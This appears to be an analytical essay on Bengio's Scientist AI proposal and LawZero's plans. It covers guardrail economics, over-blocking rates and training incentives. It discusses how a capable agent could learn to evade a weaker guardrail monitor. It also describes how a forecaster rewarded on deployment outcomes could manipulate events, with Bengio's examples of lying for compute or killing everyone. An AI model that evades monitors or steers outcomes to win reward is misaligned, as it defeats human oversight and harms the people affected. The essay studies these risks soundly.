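A one-pass predictor would lose nothing on the bent coin, but it would struggle with questions that need more steps than the network has layers. Suppose an AI agent writes 100 programs, three of which would delete a user's files because of a bug that takes many steps of reasoning to trace. A one-pass guardrail that cannot trace the bug might give every program a 3% chance of harm. Those estimates are perfectly calibrated, since three of the 100 programs are harmful, but they are useless for deciding which programs to block. A threshold of 1% blocks all of them, and a threshold of 5% blocks none. A predictor that could work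 through the code would identify the three harmful programs.

More training would help the one-pass version up to a point, since a larger network can learn to recognise more bugs in a single pass. But the number of steps would still be fixed, so the convergence to the posterior that *Safety from Honesty* assumes would probably fail on long programs. The paper's argument for accuracy refers throughout to "enough computation", and for hard questions some of that computation almost certainly has to happen after the question is asked.

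Removing the Explainer would also weaken the safety argument. When the Predictor deliberates, it can return the proposed statements along with its probability estimate, and a human can inspect them. The 2026 paper argues that a dangerous underestimate of harm is harder to hide in such a chain, because each step has a probability that must be consistent with the others. If the Predictor returned only an estimate of 0.2% from a single pass, an auditor would have no intermediate steps to check. In this design, safety would therefore be a reason for deeper computation even if no customer asked for it.

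### What exists so far

*Safety from Honesty* describes a plan and reports no trained Predictor. It sets out requirements for the training data, the objective and the guardrail, but gives no finished algorithm for labelling the data. It also specifies that the Predictor should not start from an existing language model, so builders cannot simply add an Explainer to a chatbot, although the paper suggests trying that as an experiment.

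LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025, is doing the work. In late November 2026, its research page listed the 2025 paper, the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, and an experiment on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity. None includes a working Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release about the formal safety case, states that the organisation is now researching agents built on the Predictor and has proposed experiments to test the paper's assumptions.

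Without a trained system, nobody can yet compare the Explainer's statements with an ordinary chain of thought on the same problems. In its introduction to a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours reports that Bengio thinks agents built this way might even be more capable than today's, because they would reason better or at least more clearly. Hu and colleagues' result makes the first half of that claim somewhat more plausible, but their experiments predate reasoning models such as o1 and did not involve a Scientist AI.

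The first test may come in 2027. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products that year, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026).

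## What does this demand predict for a predictor that hedges?

Bengio and colleagues do not propose a predictor that only hedges, but somebody could end up running one, for example by switching off the Explainer to save money. The market for reasoning models suggests four predictions about that stripped-down predictor and about the full design:

1. Where users can check the answers, a predictor that only hedges will lose them to one that searches.
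2. Deployed versions of the Scientist AI will lean heavily on explanations written at run time and on code outside the network.
3. A guardrail can hedge more cheaply than a system that answers questions, because refusal is an acceptable output for it, but it will block many harmless actions as a result.
4. Competition will push developers to reward search by its results.

### When users can check the answer

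When answers are easy to check, search becomes more attractive than hedging. Suppose a programmer has a bug to fix and a set of tests that take a minute to run. A reasoning model proposes fixes that work 60% of the time. When one fails, the programmer finds out within a minute and asks for another. A predictor that only hedges can estimate that someone else's fix has a 60% chance of working. That estimate may be well calibrated, but it saves at most a minute, because the programmer can run the tests to find out whether the fix works. If the only way to test the fix were to send it to a million customers, the estimate would be much more useful.

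The market evidence points the same way, since application developers sent much of their programming work to reasoning models while cheap, fast ones were available. But the fast models mostly guessed, so those developers were moving away from wrong answers. Nobody has yet observed users abandoning a model that hedged honestly, and some might have stayed with one, because they could use an honest "48%" to decide where to look harder. This is a good objection to the market evidence, but it does less to weaken the argument from easy checks, which compares search with a perfectly honest hedge.

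A hedging predictor could also keep its users by helping them search. Say the programmer has 20 candidate fixes, exactly one of which works, and each test takes an hour. Testing them in random order takes 10.5 hours on average. If the predictor always ranks the working fix among its top three, with each place equally likely, the average falls to 2 hours. The predictor only gives probabilities, and the programmer supplies the candidates and the tests, but a vendor could easily combine all of these into one search product. A hedging predictor may therefore remain in use as a component even if few people want it by itself.

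In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Bengio whether a Scientist AI might just answer "I don't know" all the time outside maths and the hard sciences. Bengio accepted that it could fail in roughly this way, by giving probabilities far from 0 and 1, either because the data contain too little information or because the system has not trained for long enough. For serious safety questions, he would rather have that than the overconfidence of current models. Ordinary customers will probably care about the cause, because a rival that searches may already have the answer if the training was too short, but has nothing better to offer if the data are missing.

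To test the prediction, a company could give half its programmers a fast model that states calibrated confidences and the other half a reasoning model, charge each team for the computing it uses, and let everyone switch models. If most of those who started with the hedging model were still using it for hard tasks after a few months, the prediction would be wrong. It could also fail if first guesses become so good that little computational uncertainty remains in the tasks people bring. The sharp fall in pretraining loss in 2026 makes this less far-fetched, although people tend to bring harder tasks as models improve.

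### Search outside the network

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding and building agents with goals. LawZero's plan allows for such agents. Once an honest predictor exists, ordinary code can query it for the probability that an action will achieve the user's goal and the probability that it will cause harm, then use those estimates to choose an action.

Take a company whose website has gone down:

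| Action | Chance that it restores the site | Chance that it destroys customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 60% | 0.1% |
| Undo the latest update | 85% | 0.4% |
| Reinstall everything | 97% | 6% |

If the company accepts at most a 1% risk to its data, the code rules out reinstalling and undoes the update. The predictor answers six questions, and a few lines of code that anyone can read select the action.

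Longer plans take far more computation. With ten possible actions at each of five steps, there are 100,000 plans, and asking two questions about each takes 200,000 calls to the predictor. The code therefore needs its own search method to choose which plans to look at. A customer using an agent like this would be buying a lot of computation per query even if each call took a single forward pass.

LawZero's early models should depend on run-time computing even more than later ones. Bengio described two kinds of experiment. LawZero would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch, and it would also continue training a larger pretrained model with the Scientist AI's objective, which is much cheaper but gives up the mathematical guarantees. A small network's first estimates are usually worse, so it has more to gain from working through explanations. DeepSeek's smaller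 V4 model, for example, more than doubled its score in contest maths when it reasoned before answering. The theory also relies on run-time computing. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* answers the objection that exact Bayesian inference is intractable partly by arguing that the Explainer reduces the error when a question comes in.

Delay is the main reason to doubt that deployed versions will work this way. If an agent takes 200 actions on a task and checking each one takes 20 seconds, the checks add more than an hour, so an operator might well use the network's direct estimate in nearly every case. Even then, the Explainer could account for most of the computing. If 2% of queries go to it and each takes 100 times as much computing as a direct estimate, those queries use about two thirds of the total.

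The simplest test is to switch off the Explainer and the outside tools in whatever LawZero releases and measure the accuracy, much as DeepSeek did with thinking in V4. If accuracy hardly changes on new questions, the prediction is wrong.

If users' demands push more of the search into the code around the Predictor, the paper's safety guarantee will cover less of the product. The guarantee applies to a single Predictor behind a guardrail, and the paper explicitly leaves the safety of agents built around the Predictor to other work.

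### What a cautious guardrail costs

A guardrail can refuse a request and still do its job, which a question-answering product mostly can't. In the interview, Bengio described how this should work when a harm is hard to define. If a statement about harm has several possible readings, its estimated probability moves away from 0 and 1, and the guardrail will probably reject the request without anyone having to resolve the ambiguity first.

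Suppose a guardrail allows only actions with less than a 1% risk of harm. It gives each of 1,000 actions a 5% risk, and these estimates are perfectly calibrated, so 50 of the actions are harmful and 950 are harmless. The guardrail blocks all 1,000, which prevents all the harm, but 19 out of 20 blocks are mistakes.

Now suppose the guardrail can search further, at $0.50 per action, by tracing what the action would do. The search settles 80% of the cases, with the same success rate for harmful and harmless actions:

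| Result of the search | Harmless actions | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Settled | 760, now allowed | 40, still blocked |
| Not settled | 190, still blocked | 10, still blocked |

The search costs $500 and frees 760 harmless actions, or about $0.66 for each one. In general, the cost per freed action is

c / (s × (1 − r))

where c is the cost of one search, s is the share of cases it settles and r is the initial risk. If the initial risk were 50% instead of 5%, each freed action would cost $1.25, because the search would spend half its effort on actions that should stay blocked.

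Whether $0.66 is a good price depends on how much a mistaken block costs. The search is well worth it if the block would ruin a task for which a customer would have paid $5, but it may not be if the agent can easily find another way to do the same thing. Searching first can also save money on human review. At $2 per review, having people check all 1,000 actions costs $2,000, while searching first and sending them only the 200 unsettled cases costs $900 in total.

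These calculations assume that the search never clears a harmful action. If it wrongly cleared 7 of the 40 harmful actions, 7 of the 767 actions allowed would be harmful, or 0.9%, just within the 1% limit. With 8 mistakes the share would exceed 1%, and the operator could no longer rely on the search's clearances at all. So the search can misjudge at most about a sixth of the harmful actions it settles. That seems achievable when harmful actions are accidents, such as a bug that deletes files, but harder when something is trying to get past the guardrail. Bengio warned that an agent trained separately, with access to the guardrail's past decisions, might learn to find the actions the guardrail gets wrong. A longer search gives the guardrail more time to detect harmful actions, but it also gives such an agent more to exploit.

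Companies already use reasoning models as guardrails. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models that read a policy written by the operator, reason about whether content breaks it, and return a verdict. OpenAI said that safety reasoning had taken up to 16% of total computing in some of its recent launches. To save computing, its own system ran smaller, faster classifiers first and sent the reasoning model only the content that needed a closer look. In some cases the reasoning model ran in the background so that the user did not have to wait.

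A cheap first stage can avoid most of the cost of searching. If the 1,000 doubtful actions came out of 100,000, searching everything would cost $50,000, while searching only the doubtful ones would cost $500, or half a cent for each action the system handles. A guardrail can therefore hedge cheaply, because the first estimate for most actions is already well below the threshold, and the system can block the rest while it determines whether a search is worth the money.

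However, the extra stage doesn't have to write out any reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that an ordinary classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples could still beat gpt-oss-safeguard. Anthropic's experience also suggests that better engineering can greatly reduce refusals. Its first constitutional classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests and answers, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it described a successor that used light classifiers on all traffic and heavier ones only on suspicious exchanges, and had a refusal rate of 0.05%.

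Small differences in these rates matter for agents because an agent has to pass the guardrail at every action. If a harmless task takes 200 actions and the guardrail wrongly blocks each with a probability of 0.38%, 53% of such tasks will be blocked at least once. At 0.05%, fewer than 10% will. These estimates are rough because they treat blocks as independent and use rates from chatbot traffic. A block can also do damage if it stops an agent partway through a task, such as moving a hospital's records from one database to another.

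It is unclear how much computing a Scientist AI guardrail would need. Bengio expects it to need less than a full agent because it specialises in predicting harm. But he agreed when Wiblin suggested that an equally capable monitor would roughly double the cost of computing. He also argued that an agent could find loopholes in a monitor less intelligent than itself. A guardrail that uses less computing may therefore be good enough to protect against accidents but too weak to protect against a capable agent that is working against it.

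The claim about mistaken blocks would be wrong if operators left a guardrail like the one in the example running for months and neither they nor their customers minded. The claim that hedging takes less computation would be wrong if safe operation required a long search on nearly every action. To measure what the search adds, an operator should compare guardrails that let through the same number of harmful actions, since any guardrail can block fewer actions by raising its threshold.

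### Rewarding search by its results

Rewarding "results" can mean rewarding the Explainer when its statements improve the Predictor's estimates on a fixed set of problems. The rule of consequence-invariant training seems to allow this, and competition will almost certainly push developers to do it, since similar rewards made reasoning models strong. Rewarding results can also mean deploying the system, watching what happens in the world, and rewarding whatever kinds of search led to good outcomes, which would break the rule.

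An election shows what goes wrong. Suppose two candidates each have a 50% chance of winning. An honest forecaster says so and has an expected Brier score of 0.25. Now suppose voters trust the forecaster so much that publishing "90% for the first candidate" gives that candidate a 90% chance. The forecast is then calibrated, and its expected score is 0.09. The forecaster has learned nothing about politics, but a developer who rewards accuracy after deployment has just rewarded it for deciding the election. In the interview Bengio gave more extreme versions, in which a forecaster lies now to get more computing later, or makes the world easier to predict by killing everyone. (He once showed a room of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that said only "Reinforcement learning is evil".)

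Companies are under commercial pressure to do this. An agent that handles refunds leaves a record of which conversations ended with a satisfied customer, and rewarding those conversations is an obvious way to improve it. Bengio describes companies as caught in a race in which one that put safety first would hold back its dangerous models and fall out of the competition.

### Does useful search need goals?

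The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that the pressure would exist even without competitors, because a system that only answers questions has two disadvantages. Its owner has to carry out the advice, which is slow and expensive. Its answers will also be worse, because thinking well involves choosing what to compute, which data to look at and when to stop, and a system that learns from the results of such choices will make them better. Coming up with a really new idea takes a long series of decisions about what to think about next, and Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, has similarly argued that a system needs reinforcement learning over its thoughts to get good at those decisions.

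The argument shows that useful search needs learned choices about computation, but not that it needs goals in the outside world. An Explainer that tries divisors of 2,491 at random will waste a lot of time, and one that has learned from experience which candidates tend to work will do better. It has learned only about numbers, though, and it can choose the next divisor well without any preference about what happens after it gives the answer.

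The gap narrows as the problems become more like those in the real world. Training probably encourages goals more strongly when its rewards depend on more of the world and on longer periods of time. A reward for factoring a number is near the low end of this scale, and a reward for raising a company's share price over several years is near the high end. Using only the safer rewards near the low end may take far more computation to reach the same ability. If customers insist on that ability, the developer has to use the extra computation, and a much larger training run might produce goals in another way. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

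*Safety from Honesty* has a formal version of the issue. It considers all the networks that fit the training data about equally well and asks what share of them would be dangerous. Its bound is

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

where R is the largest dangerous share at any level of fit among randomly initialised networks, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Take some made-up numbers. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million. If training happens to favour dangerous networks by a factor of 100 million, the bound rises to 10%.

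The paper argues that C should be small, because training never rewards a Predictor for what its outputs bring about, so any connection with danger has to be accidental. But a network that is very good at planning may both fit the data well and be more likely to be dangerous, so selecting for good search could raise C even if no one rewards a real-world outcome. The paper proposes taking networks that fit the data equally well and testing whether anything visible to the training process, such as the size of the gradients, predicts which of them belong to a harmless stand-in for the dangerous group. Strong predictions would weaken the case for the bound.

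### Experiments and practical skill

Critics of the Scientist AI also argue that a system that cannot act will fall behind even at science, because it will always know less about causes than one that intervenes. For example, if patients who take a drug recover more often, the drug may work, or doctors may be giving it to healthier patients. Researchers can find out which by randomly assigning the drug, but not by collecting more records of the same kind.

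The appendix of *Safety from Honesty* answers the objection that passive systems will lose to active ones by separating the part that acts from the part that has to stay honest. The surrounding code, or a person, can run the experiment and give the result to the Predictor. Bengio added in the interview that a good predictor can also help choose the experiment. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Experiment A comes out positive 90% of the time under one theory and 10% under the other, while for experiment B the figures are 60% and 40%. The expected information gain is 0.368 nats for A and 0.020 for B, so A is about 18 times as informative. The code can rank experiments this way and let the guardrail veto any that might hurt someone. The Predictor can also learn from experiments other people have already run, since a randomised drug trial is equally informative whoever runs it.

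So a Scientist AI could learn more than correlations, but whether it would match an ordinary agent's practical skill is less clear. Wiblin pointed out that language models a year or two earlier knew a huge amount but struggled to navigate a web page until they had a lot of extra training. Bengio replied that a Scientist AI could learn such skills from records of what happened when other agents acted. That should work for common situations, but a new agent makes its own mistakes, and records of competent agents may contain few examples of how to recover from them. The design allows developers to record those mistakes and include them in the next training run. A rival that learns directly from each day's results would still improve faster between runs.

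Bengio expects no loss of capability overall, and perhaps a gain, partly because the system would learn causes that still hold when circumstances change. He also expects its training to cost about the same. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing in the approach if that were true. Bengio answered that they had not seen the mathematics, which he had yet to publish, and that competition leaves them little attention for anything except small changes to their current methods. The first explanation has become weaker since the paper came out in July 2026. If the second is right, it is a reason to expect companies to be slow to adopt a safer method even when it performs just as well.

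### Public money

Some demand for AI comes from buyers who are not looking for the fastest agent. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAD $300 million for its work on a new form of advanced AI. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) reports that the money will pay for a larger research team, an office in Berlin, and dedicated computing in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. The two governments' joint declaration in February had already named work like LawZero's as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

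LawZero had already attracted smaller backers. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant. That August, it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, which hoped to support scientific research as well as safety (LawZero, 2025). In July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA (LawZero, 2026).

The best objection to the prediction that competition will corrupt the training is that a non-profit with public funding doesn't need to reward whatever pleases customers. LawZero says it chose its legal form to insulate itself from market and government pressures, and its funders have paid for research on honest prediction before there is a product to sell.

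The objection has limits, though. The investment is at most $300 million, and in the interview, before the announcement, Bengio called even hundreds of millions "peanuts" beside what the leading companies have. He thought it was enough for a proof of concept, but a full-scale model needs billions, and companies, governments or philanthropists would have to find the proof of concept convincing before they spent that much. If companies build the full-scale model, they will face the same competition as before. Governments also compete with each other. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, described the investment partly as a way to strengthen the country's sovereign AI capacity. A government that wants to keep up with other countries may also lose patience with a system that is safe but slower to improve.

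The prediction about live rewards would be wrong if a developer sold agents for a year or more without training them on the results of their deployment, and those agents stayed competitive with rivals on long tasks. LawZero's planned experiments could give an earlier indication. Bengio wants to compare the honesty and capability of models of the same size trained on the same data, some with the usual objective and some with the Scientist AI's. If the Scientist AI versions are equally capable, developers will have much less reason to reward live results.

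A drop in capability would be harder to interpret. LawZero has found that most open-weight models lose points on standard benchmarks after a little further training on anything, probably because their developers tuned them too closely to those tests. A model that scored worse after training on the Scientist AI's objective might have lost only the advantage from that tuning. To find out, LawZero could give a second copy of the model the same amount of ordinary training and compare the two.
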